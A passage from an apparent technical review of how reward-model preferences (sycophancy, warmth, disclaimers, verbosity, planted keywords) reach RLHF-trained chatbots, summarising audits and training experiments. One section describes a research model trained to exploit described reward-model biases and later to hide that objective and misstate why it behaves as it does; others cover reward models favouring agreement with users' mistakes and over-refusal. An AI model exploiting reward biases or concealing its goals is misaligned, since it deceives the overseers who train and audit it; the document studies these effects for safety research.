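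Triple spacing is a more extreme case. Its effect averaged only 0.07 across all 20 topics, but ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was positive on 13 topics and negative on seven. If those effects also held between a policy's natural replies, ideal training at $\beta=1$ would multiply the odds of triple spacing by about 11 on conspiracy prompts and divide them by about 40 on workplace emails.

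Ghazaryan and Dönmez found similar cancellation in a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. They gave reward models a short context and two continuations, one that fits a social stereotype and one that contradicts it. The Skywork model favored the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations, but in 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion. Its overall rate was 51%, which looks neutral.

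A reward model could well treat warmth the same way, rewarding it in emotional support and penalizing it in code review. An overall score near zero would then be wrong for both topics. To predict a persona, an auditor needs a score for each topic and the share of each topic in the training prompts. Even that may not be enough, because habits the policy learns in one topic can spread to others.

### Disclaimers, referrals and reporting checklists

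Several of the confirmed biases involve advice or disclaimers that the user did not ask for. The effects below are averages over the three rewriters.

| Prompt topic | Text added to the reply | Gain in score | Judge preferred it | Sampled replies that already had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Opening claim to be objective and free of political bias | 1.27 | 39% | 0.4% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental-health professional if the topic is distressing | 2.82 | 21% | 6% |
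| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to document observations or gather evidence | 1.21 | 33% | 17% |
| Conspiracy theories | Assurance that staying vigilant is responsible scepticism | 0.56 | 22% | 33% |
| Unethical behaviour | Short checklist for reporting the behaviour to a platform or the police | 1.47 | 20% | 0% |
| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | 1.19 | 34% | 5.5% |

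The mental-health referral and the reporting checklist come closest to moral commentary in these results. The assurance about vigilance is closer to flattery because it compliments the user for holding a doubtful belief carefully.

On the same prompts about unethical behaviour, the model also rewards adding a list of mistakes that get people caught, which is mostly useful to wrongdoers, so we shouldn't conclude that it rewards moralising. Both additions may score well because of the replies they were added to. The paper prints three randomly chosen pairs for some traits. In all three pairs for the "common mistakes" trait, and two of the three for the referral, the original reply was a refusal of one or two sentences, such as "I can't help with that." Adding almost any relevant sentence might improve the score of such a short reply. Adding an equally long sentence with no moral content would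 test this, but the paper reports no such control.

The base rates in the last column of the table affect what a policy could learn. If the gains also held between naturally written replies, the ideal policy at $\beta=1$ would raise the share of replies with a mental-health referral from 6% to about 52%, but the share with the political disclaimer only from 0.4% to 1.4%. The sampled replies came from a mixture of six chatbots, so the figures for any one starting policy would differ.

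Other research comes close to testing how reward models score moral commentary. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used stories in which a character follows or breaks a social norm. Five leading reward models gave the higher score to the norm-following action in 88% to 95% of pairs, although the prompt never stated the norm. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Misaligned by Reward*, tested five older or weaker reward models, which did so in only 55% to 70% of pairs. Newer models therefore seem much better at identifying good conduct. But these results concern what happens in a story, just as the moral word rankings concerned what is valuable. A reward model could score a kind act above a cruel one and still penalise a reply that lectures the user about kindness.

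The closest study of refusal wording is by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*. GPT-4o answered each of a set of questionable requests in five ways:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that suggests a safer topic
- partial compliance, meaning general information with nothing the user could act on
- full compliance

In a study of 480 people, participants liked full compliance best, even when playing a user with bad intentions. Among the other four kinds of response, they preferred partial compliance, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

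Five open reward models and GPT-4o then scored the same five kinds of reply. They often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four, and several ranked the flat refusal first when the user's stated purpose was malicious. On a second set of requests that looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the user's stated purpose, while the others ranked it lower.

The experiment can't establish that a preference for flat refusals over refusals with reasons is a preference against moral commentary. A reason can be a rebuke or a neutral reference to safety, and Zheng and colleagues did not separate the two. The replies also differed in length and content.

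No audit seems to have compared replies that differ only in whether they lecture the user. This gap is significant because trained policies refuse in a recognisable way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that chatbots' refusals tend to express disapproval and state what the user ought to do. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, none contained hedging, and only 3% opened with a softening explanation. It is not known whether the chatbots learned this from reward models.

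Existing measures won't settle the question either. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains policies with the same Skywork model that Wang and colleagues audited, plus a language model that grades refusals from 1 to 5. The grader gives a 5 for scolding the user, for refusing safe requests on a related topic, or for ending the conversation. The average grade could therefore fall because the policy refuses less often, even if its remaining refusals moralise just as much.

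### What the judge filters out

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little because they think people would clearly find the biases in their examples undesirable, but they did not test this with human raters. Their confidence is reasonable for triple spacing, which the judge rejected 98% of the time. The case is less clear for the political disclaimer, which the judge preferred in 39% of pairs. A different judge might have preferred it in more than half.

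The verdict can also depend on which model did the editing. The judge preferred the edited version in 55% of pairs when Claude Haiku 4.5 added the encouragement to gather evidence, but in 11% when Grok 4.1 Fast added it.

More seriously, the judge may share the reward model's biases. In the Bharadwaj study, chatbot judges, including an earlier Claude model, chose sycophantic replies far more often than people did. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favours such replies, the search would discard a reward model's preference for them because it would fail the test $J(A)<0.5$. So the absence of general sycophancy from the final list is only weak evidence that the reward model doesn't favour it.

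Even with a perfect judge, the filter also discards traits that everyone likes, and a reward model can shape a policy's persona through those traits. The search rejected "Hope this helps!" because the judge did not dislike it. It rejected a sentence explaining what would change the chatbot's view for the same reason, though that sentence added 1.7 to 3.1 points on political questions. Either could affect how a policy comes across far more than triple spacing would. The search also found no biases on emotional support or moral dilemmas, where a persona is most visible. The reward model may have no strong preferences there, or the judge may share them.

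The search could also have missed some preferences. To check how many it misses, the researchers planted artificial preferences in a reward model and tried to recover them. The proposal stage worked best when some of the sampled replies had the trait and others didn't. If none of the six chatbots lectured users about ordinary requests, a language model comparing their replies would be unlikely to propose lecturing as a trait.

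An auditor studying personas could run the same search without the judge, keep every trait with a large reward gap, and then ask people about the results.

### Explaining individual scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) uses human choices instead of a judge's to identify biases. It trains a language model with 4 to 12 billion parameters to read two replies and explain why the reward model scored one higher. The trained explainer can work on new pairs without another search.

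The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then samples several explanations for each pair, and a rewriter tests each one with two edits. If the explanation is right, adding the proposed trait to the lower-scoring reply should raise its score, and removing the trait from the higher-scoring reply should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples for a round of DPO, and an equal number of failures become the rejected ones.

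One example uses the question "Why can cattle fly?" Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct correction from a better answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so a quarter would pass by chance if each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score.

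He and colleagues also combined the explanations for 100 pairs into a list of 15 general preferences of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. Some resemble the traits in persona audits:

- a friendly, validating manner
- openness about uncertainty and false premises
- extra explanation that adds little information
- warnings about safety, legal or ethical risks, with advice toward a safer course

The last is another hint that a reward model may favour moral commentary, though a warning about mixing cleaning products would also fit the description. The list doesn't include effect sizes or the topics each preference applies to. It also includes a preference for plain answers with little embellishment, which seems to conflict with the preferences for a friendly manner and extra explanation. These preferences could all be real on different prompts, but then the list isn't enough to predict what a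 policy will do on a given prompt.

A trait counted as a possible bias only if it passed both editing tests on a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. This avoids relying on a language model's taste, but people may have liked the trait the explainer picked out and rejected the reply because it contained an error.

The six suspected biases found in 50 pairs include decisive wording, precise statements of confidence that make a reply seem better calibrated, and repeating the user's details or feelings to appear thorough and empathetic. The researchers then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the worse reply had one of these traits. RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7% on a benchmark of misleading replies, compared with 76.2% when retrained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. A small Skywork model gained only about one point overall, and its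 accuracy on the sycophancy questions fell from 79.5% to 77.1%. The researchers did not train a policy in any of these experiments.

OpenAI has applied a related method to unreleased reward models. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a grading guide that would lead an LLM judge to make the same choices as a reward model. They did this for one reward model trained on the choices of ordinary users and another trained on the choices of experts who knew the company's policies.

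The guide for the ordinary users' model favours warm or confident language, affirming the user's feelings and accepting the user's premise. It also suggests that the model may penalise excessive caution. The experts' guide favours refusals of under 60 words without too much apology and discourages excessive validation. The two groups saw different prompts and replies, so their tastes may not explain the whole difference. For the ordinary users' model, the guides matched about 76% of its choices on new pairs. Sodhi and colleagues add that a single guide can be too coarse when preferences vary between kinds of prompt.

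## Training experiments that plant or reward a trait

A few experiments go beyond auditing reward models and test whether their preferences reach the policy. Some researchers measured a preference that open reward models already had, then applied optimisation pressure. Others planted a preference themselves, so they knew the cause in advance. The effects ranged from a shift too small to notice in conversation to a word that appeared in every reply.

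### Agreeing with a mistaken guess

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tests its covariance theorem on real reward models. Shapira and colleagues used prompts from SycophancyEval, which adds pressure from the user to general-knowledge questions. In one version, the user suggests an answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adding that they think it can but aren't sure. In the other, the chatbot has already answered and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

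A chatbot then wrote 128 replies to each prompt, half under a hidden instruction to support the user's view without correcting it and half under one to put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored the replies. All three were trained on human comparisons, not AI labels. The researchers calculated the reward gap between the agreeing and correcting replies to each prompt.

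The reward models scored endorsing the user's mistake higher than correcting it on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. That share was similar for all three reward models and across question sources, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

To test the effect of optimisation pressure, the researchers sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different policy, a Llama 3 model. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning replies, so the test is less demanding than it sounds. Still, the result shows that the sign of a gap can carry over from replies one chatbot wrote to order to replies another wrote naturally. This is useful to auditors, who often can't sample from the policy they care about. The researchers did not test whether agreement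 changed more on prompts with larger gaps, so the experiment supports using the gap to predict the direction of a change but not its size.

The evidence from actual training is more limited. Shapira and colleagues compared the same Llama 3 model with a public version that other developers had trained further with PPO, and the trained version agreed with users more often. The comparison had no matched run, and the developers had probably used a different reward model. Agreement also rose across the full set of prompts, although only a minority had a positive gap. The positive gaps may have been larger than the negative ones, or the policy may have learned to agree on some prompts and generalized to others.

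Tone also complicates the measurement. In the sample replies about muscle and fat, the agreeing one includes "you're basically right", while the correcting one opens with "Actually, the correct answer is No." The researchers acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging or assertive style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. A reward model that favors encouragement could therefore produce the same gap as one that favors agreement, although the two might give a policy quite different personas.

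### A planted habit that barely reached the policy

Researchers who plant a preference know what the reward model is responding to. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted one in *Behavioral Canaries* to detect companies that train on customers' private documents. An auditor uploads documents that contain a random marker and gives better feedback when the chatbot's answer includes an odd flourish. The flourishes were emoji, runs of punctuation, or invented signatures such as "ZXYPRKLMQST". If the company trains on those documents, its chatbot should become more likely to produce the flourish when it reads the marker.

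The researchers simulated the whole process with two small models, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. The tasks were answering questions about documents (the RepliQA dataset) and summarising meetings (QMSUM). Only 1% of the training examples contained the marker. For these, the simulated feedback raised the chance of approval by up to 10 percentage points if the reply had the flourish and lowered it if not. The researchers trained a reward model on the feedback, then used it to train a policy with PPO or GRPO.

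| Dataset | Rise in the reward model's score for the flourish when the marker is present | Rise in the policy's log-probability of the flourish | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 0.48 | 0.08 | 17% |
| QMSUM | 0.53 | 0.12 | 23% |

The reward model learned the preference in full. Raising the approval rate from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the log-odds, close to the measured differences in score. The preference weakened afterwards, in the policy. Chen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a "lossy transmission" process that passes on 17% to 23% of the reward model's signal.

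The 17% ratio is not a share, because it divides two quantities with different units. The 0.48 is a difference in reward, and the 0.08 is a difference in the natural logarithm of a probability, which means the marker makes the flourish about 8% more likely. If a developer multiplied every reward and the KL penalty by 10, the ideal policy would not change, but the ratio would drop from 17% to 1.7%.

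The policy fell much further short of the ideal than "17%" suggests. The exponential formula is a better standard of comparison. Under this formula, a reward difference of 0.48 should change the log-probability by about $0.48\beta$ if nothing else differs between the two documents. The KL weight was 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO, so $\beta$ was 100 or 25. Even with $\beta$ at 25, the log-probability should change by 12, which would make the flourish more than 100,000 times as likely.

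Chen and colleagues say the weakening is consistent with the KL penalty, but the penalty was so light that the length of the run is a likelier limit, as the policy made only one pass over the data. Another likely reason is that a policy hardly ever writes a random string of capitals unprompted, so training has little to reinforce. The researchers noticed this problem and worded the training prompts to make the string appear more often.

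The study comes closer than most to a matched comparison. For each dataset, the team trained 50 policies with the documents and 50 without them. A threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without the documents correctly flagged 67% of those trained with them on RepliQA and 60% on QMSUM. An experimenter who trains a single policy and sees no change may therefore have had one of the runs in which the planted preference goes undetected.

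The effect was also weaker when 0.5% of the examples had the marker, and close to zero at 0.1%. Invented signatures produced the largest effect and punctuation the smallest. Neither the training algorithm (PPO or GRPO) nor the base model made a significant difference.

### A planted keyword that took over

A preference of similar size had a very different effect in an experiment by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*. They first fine-tuned the starting policy, Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", it was about equally likely to write a helpful, safe reply that kept mentioning "AI" or an unhelpful or harmful reply that did not mention it. This setup is artificial, but something similar could arise by accident if a policy's most careful replies were also its warmest.

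GPT-4.1 ranked four of the policy's replies to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the chosen reply contained the keyword "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 was not rewarding the keyword itself, since it chose the reply without "AI" 79% of the time when the researchers showed it pairs with similar content. Human participants who judged replies to about 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

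The labels record which reply won but not why, so the reward model learned to like the keyword as well as the quality. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, and the average scores were 5.84 and 5.23. Optimisation then amplified the keyword:

- Before training, 19% of the policy's replies contained it.
- With best-of-N, the share rose to 60% at N = 16.
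- With PPO and with DPO, it reached 100%.

Only about 20% of the prompts in the dataset contain "can you", so the keyword spread far beyond the prompts meant to trigger it. The replies also improved as the keyword spread, so a developer watching only quality could easily miss the problem.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with four open reward models that had never seen the tampered data. One was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the automated search for biases. The others were URM, QRM and SARM. All four usually penalised the keyword in edited pairs, yet selecting replies with them still made it more common. The paper's average scores explain why:

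| Reward model | How often it favoured "AI" in edited pairs | Gap in edited pairs | Gap between the policy's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tampered pairs | 76.9% | +0.61 | +8.48 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |

An auditor with only the edited pairs would have expected four of these five reward models to make the keyword rarer. Scoring the policy's own replies correctly predicts whether the keyword becomes more or less common for all five. The invented flattery example showed the same reversal, and here it happened with widely used reward models. The open reward models preferred good replies, and the link between good replies and "AI" came from the starting policy, so it is misleading to say that these reward models caused the keyword to spread.

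Two other starting policies confirm that the link between the keyword and reply quality matters. Best-of-16 raised the share of replies with the keyword from 11% to 33% when those replies were only slightly better than the others, and did not raise it when the two kinds of reply were about equally good.

Three reward models designed to resist irrelevant features did not solve the problem. With InfoRM and RRM, the keyword appeared in at most 59% and 67% of replies under PPO, but the trained policies beat the starting policy in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With WARM, the trained policy won more than 90% of comparisons, but the keyword again reached 100% of replies.

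The test most relevant to ordinary training started from policies without the defect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on everyday dialogues, built reward models from them with the tampered pairs, and ran PPO. At the checkpoint with the best replies, the keyword's frequency had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. Best-of-N with SARM made the keyword slightly rarer in both, so the planted preference probably caused the rise. A PPO run against an untampered reward model would have been a proper matched comparison.

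### Why one trait faded and the other spread

The planted preferences were about equally strong when measured on replies that differed mainly in the trait or the marker. Most other features of the two experiments made the keyword more likely to be amplified.

| | *Behavioral Canaries* | *Alignment Tampering* |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference due to the planted preference | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.61 |
| How common the trait was before training | Very rare without an instruction | 19% of replies |
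| Share of the preference data that favoured it | 1% | 41% |
| Were replies with the trait better in other ways? | No | Yes |
| When the feedback favoured it | Only when the document had the marker | Whenever the better reply contained it |
| KL weight | 0.01 (PPO), 0.04 (GRPO) | 0.001 (PPO) |

To separate the flourish from reply quality, Chen and colleagues removed it before judging quality and kept the average reward about the same with and without it. Hahm and colleagues instead deliberately tied the keyword to quality, so every improvement in the policy's replies also made the keyword more common.

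Part of the contrast arises because one team reported changes in log-probability and the other reported percentages of replies. Log-odds allow a rough comparison, because they are almost the same as log-probabilities for very rare events. The rise from 10.0% to 21.4% in the Qwen3 model is a change of 0.90 in log-odds, and the rise from 11.0% to 15.0% in the Llama model is 0.36. The flourish changed by 0.08 to 0.12 in log-probability. A rise from 19% to 99%, slightly smaller than the main tampering result, would be a change of 6 in log-odds.

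On this scale, the policies without the defect are much closer to the flourish than to the main tampering result, so the link between keyword and quality probably explains most of the amplification. The remaining difference could come from how common the trait was at the start, the lighter KL penalty or the amount of tampered data. The amount may matter less than it appears to in the table, because Hahm and colleagues found that 5% of tampered pairs in an otherwise ordinary dataset was enough to make the keyword spread under best-of-N. No one has varied these features one at a time in a single experiment.

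Warmth, hedging and flattery resemble the keyword more than the flourish in that ordinary chatbots already produce them, they fit almost any topic, and they can easily accompany good or bad replies. That makes amplification plausible, but the experiments do not show how large it would be for any natural trait. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether their effect arises in normal training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which follows a different bias mathematically from the raters to the policy, does not measure its size in real systems.

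### Rewarding empathy

Of the five persona traits, warmth has the most direct training evidence, although much of it doesn't involve a reward. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chatbots to imitate warm replies. To produce these replies, they had a language model rewrite the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations. They instructed it to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, while keeping the facts and adding little text. They concluded that the fine-tuned models were less accurate and more sycophantic.

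Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) objected in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that fine-tuning on any such conversations might do the same damage. To separate the effect of tone from that of the data, they assembled 15,870 conversations of the same kind and trained three chatbots on them, one with the original replies, one with warm rewrites, and one with adaptive rewrites that were warm only when the user's message was emotional or personal. GPT-4o then rated the chatbots' answers to mental-health questions from CounselBench from 1 to 5.

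| Chatbot | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites | Trained on adaptive rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 | 3.32 |

The Qwen row shows why a matched run is useful. The model's rating rose by only 0.05 after warm training, but it fell by 0.91 after training on the original replies, so the warm tone added 0.96 points. For the other two models, it added 1.03 and 1.30. Training on the adaptive rewrites produced ratings only 0.11 to 0.13 points higher than training on the original replies.

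Accuracy often fell even when training added no warmth. Training on the original replies lowered the Llama model's score on school mathematics by 14 percentage points, while training on the warm rewrites raised it by 2. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models did better after training on the warm rewrites than on the original replies. Results were less consistent on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the Llama and Qwen models each scored 4 points lower with the warm rewrites than with the originals, and the DeepSeek model scored 9 points higher.

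These results undermine the claim that warmth must make a model unreliable. The control is imperfect, however, because a language model rewrote only the warm replies and may have improved or damaged them in other ways. A neutral rewrite of the same conversations would control for this, much as rewriting both replies does in an audit.

Shi and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that rewarded empathy directly. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training prompts were 3,000 messages from people in emotional situations, each with a description of the person and their circumstances. The policy wrote a short analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply. A language model, GLM-4-9B, rated three things:

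- how well the analysis captured the user's point of view
- how warmly and skilfully the reply expressed itself
- how well the reply met the user's unspoken needs

The reward was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which stays low if any of them is low. Smaller terms penalised very long outputs and rewarded clear, accurate content. GRPO trained the policy for 500 steps, with a KL weight of 0.01.

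| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CounselBench rating (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA, factual recall | 35% | 29% |
| MASK, honesty about beliefs | 26% | 20% |
| Questions answered without sycophancy | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| School mathematics | 87% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 77% | 77% |
| Writing computer code | 45% | 49% |

The CounselBench rating rose even though the test prompt asked for direct answers without emotional language, so the policy seems to have learned a behavior that persists outside the training prompts.

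The declines are less certain. MASK has only 125 questions, so a fall of 6 points is about eight answers and could be chance. The fall on TriviaQA is more convincing because it has 500 questions, but it counts only exact matches, so a chattier answer can be marked wrong even when the fact is right. Sycophancy barely changed, but it had little room to get worse because the policy already gave the sycophantic answer about 96% of the time.

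This experiment lacks the control that made the other one informative. The researchers did not train a policy on the same emotional messages without the empathy reward, so the fall in recall could come from the reward or from the narrow range of prompts. Part of the gain in empathy could also come from the prompts or from the instruction to analyse the user's feelings first. A second GRPO run that kept only the terms for length and content would separate these possibilities. The experiment also used only one run of one model, which is a limitation given how much identical runs differed in *Behavioral Canaries*.

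The judge was also a chatbot with written instructions to look for empathy, rather than a reward model of the kind that auditors download, so its preference was known in advance. The result shows that a policy becomes more empathetic when it is explicitly rewarded for empathy, but not whether a general-purpose reward model with a mild preference for warm replies would have the same effect.

### Learning from descriptions of reward models

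In the training runs above, the trait came from a reward, a defect in the starting policy, or imitation of replies that already had it. A policy can also take on a trait because it was trained on text that describes reward models as scoring that trait highly. Anthropic created such a policy in early 2025 as an exercise for auditors, who had to discover its hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released the model and its training data.

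They first trained the model on synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases of reward models as the findings of an Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, answers that recommend films, and numbers with unnecessary decimal places, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor.

The next stage rewarded the model for acting on the descriptions. The researchers sampled several replies to each prompt, and for some of them told the model to maximise the reward model's score. No real reward model was involved. Instead, a language model counted how many of the described biases each reply exploited, and that count served as the reward. The researchers then paired the two highest-scoring replies with the two lowest for a round of DPO.

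The researchers held out five of the biases by removing every training example in which their classifier judged that one of them appeared or could have appeared. After DPO, the model exploited these five more often, as well as the biases it had been trained to exploit. Its training documents had described the five, but it had not been rewarded for exploiting them. The most likely explanation is that it learned a general rule, to do whatever reward models are said to like, and filled in the details from the documents.

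That generalisation depended on the training method. When the team fine-tuned the model to imitate the high-scoring replies, it exploited the held-out biases less often than before. They suspect that their filter missed examples where a held-out bias could have appeared but did not, and that imitation taught the model to leave it out. DPO probably avoided this because it learns from the contrast between two replies, and neither reply in such a pair would have shown the bias.

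Sheshadri and colleagues also analyzed the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature was active on the documents that described the biases, and also when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. This overlap suggests that these unrelated habits share a cause, although the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so it is not specific to reward-seeking.

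The model's explanations of its habits became unreliable after a final stage of training taught it to conceal its objective. Before that stage, when a user asked about its habit of giving odds alongside percentages, it attributed the habit to biases in reward models. Afterwards, it said it just found this a helpful way to express probabilities.

Someone who didn't know how this policy was trained might reasonably attribute the chocolate and the film recommendations to a reward model. But an audit of real reward models would find no such preference unless one of them happened to have it. To find the cause, an auditor would have to search the policy's training documents or do a matched run on a model that wasn't trained on them.

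## Training experiments that remove a preference

Planting a preference in a reward model can give a policy a new habit, but an ordinary chatbot's habits may have other causes. To test whether a reward model's existing preference explains a trait, researchers can edit the preference out, then train one policy against the original reward model and a matched policy against the edited version. If the preference caused the trait, the second policy should show less of it.

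Removing a preference is a stricter test than planting one because it can show that the preference doesn't explain the trait. If the trait grows just as much in the run without the preference as in the run with it, the preference may still be real, but the cause must be something the two runs share.

The result depends on how precisely the edit removes the preference. An edit meant to remove a preference for length might also remove a preference for thoroughness, or it might shrink every score and so weaken the training as a whole. Even if the edit removes only the intended preference, the policy can still show the trait if replies with that trait score well for other reasons.

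### Projecting a trait out of the activations

A reward model converts the prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, its activations $h$. The last layer usually multiplies each number by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant $b$ to get the score, $r = w\cdot h + b$.

Fein and colleagues, who measured the biases against padding and hedging, also tried to remove them. They averaged $h$ over replies with a trait, subtracted the average over replies without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents the trait. They then removed the part of every reply's activations that lies along $p$:

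$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r' = r-(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$$

Two replies whose activations differ only along $p$ now get the same score.

The edit worked for length and hedging. In the old DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. After the hedging edit, all five reward models preferred the direct answer on questions they got right and the hedged answer on questions they got wrong, which is close to ideal. The hedging direction came from one stock sentence, but the edit also changed which ordinary replies the models preferred. When the original and edited models disagreed on RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 rated the edited models' choices as expressing more uncertainty.

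In three of the five models, a similar edit reduced a preference for answer options in certain positions, such as last in a list. None of these edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more than 0.8 points.

An edit can still discard useful information. The researchers built directions for the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high" and removed all of these directions. In the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, the correlation between the preferred confidence label and getting the question right rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In the Llama-based Skywork model, the full edit lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although a half-strength edit left it unchanged. In that model, the directions apparently carried information about whether an answer was correct.

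The edit could not reduce the preference for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestions without also reducing the preference for agreeing with correct ones or causing some other problem. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares its direction with signals the reward model needs. They put the preference for a particular language model's style in the same category, because it is entangled with content and may have several causes that vary with the prompt.

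The study trained no policies. Its closest test was best-of-N selection with the length edit on the 512 everyday prompts. The average correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, the selected replies also had a higher length-adjusted win rate. The researchers built a new length direction from everyday prompts for this test instead of reusing the one from maths problems, so an auditor can't assume that one direction will work for every kind of prompt. They didn't run this test for hedging, which matters more to persona.

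### BiasReducer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, did train policies. Their method changes the weights $w$ in the last layer, but for a linear last layer this is the same kind of edit, since removing $p$ from the activations gives the same scores as removing it from the weights. The method has three stages:

1. A small encoder learns from about 54,000 Skywork preference pairs to track seven traits in the activations: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Simple text measurements teach it what to track, along with rewritten replies for every trait except hedging.
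2. For each trait, the method finds the direction $C$ in which activations vary with the encoder's reading, and changes the weights to $w-\lambda\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}C$. At $\lambda=1$ this is a full projection, and above 1 it goes past neutral. The method picks the $\lambda$ that changes scores most without costing more than two percentage points of accuracy on other Skywork pairs.
3. Given a new set of replies, the method ranks the traits by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then combines up to four edits. It does not need to know which replies people preferred.

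The edits raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks, but those gains are hard to interpret. One benchmark contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter reply and the longer one was at least 1.3 times its length. Average accuracy on it rose from 33% to 51%. A reward model that always chose the shorter reply would score 100%, so a higher score could come from either removing the bias or reversing it.

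The policy experiments are more informative. The researchers edited RM-Mistral-7B and used it with two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For best-of-N, the original and edited reward models chose from the same replies. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the quality of the chosen replies from 1 to 10 and judged whether each was longer than the request warranted.

With 256 replies per prompt, the edit reduced the share of verbose choices from 65% to 59% for Qwen and from 74% to 62% for Llama. The average choice was about 40 words shorter in both cases, and quality hardly changed (4.96 against 4.97 for Qwen, 4.43 against 4.49 for Llama).

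The researchers also trained both policies with GRPO. In each comparison, the two runs had the same starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and schedule, so they count as a matched pair. The table gives the results on 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Training | Quality | Verbose replies | Sycophantic replies | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original reward model | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
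| | Edited reward model | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original reward model | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited reward model | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The Qwen result fits a causal explanation. Training against the original reward model raised the share of verbose replies by 21 percentage points, and the edit prevented 16 points of that increase and 46 of the 57 extra words. Most of this policy's added verbosity therefore came from preferences that the edit removed.

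The Llama result is less clear. Training against the original reward model barely increased verbosity, and training against the edited one lowered it to 11 points below its starting level. Cancelling a preference would normally return the policy to about 66%. The combined edits may have reversed the preference, or other features that the model rewards may be more common in concise replies. With only 100 prompts, chance could also explain much of the difference.

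The edit also covered several traits at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Qwen's verbosity came from a preference for length and how much from other traits, such as formatting. Running GRPO with one edit at a time would separate these effects. Each sycophancy figure amounts to a few replies, and the judge counted both flattery and unwarranted agreement as sycophancy.

The judge also checked whether replies were more confident than their evidence allowed, but the paper reports no figures for this. Those figures would have been useful because the confidence of replies can change when developers discourage long ones.

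### A length penalty that changed confidence

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the Fein audit. They subtracted a penalty from the score for every token in the reply:

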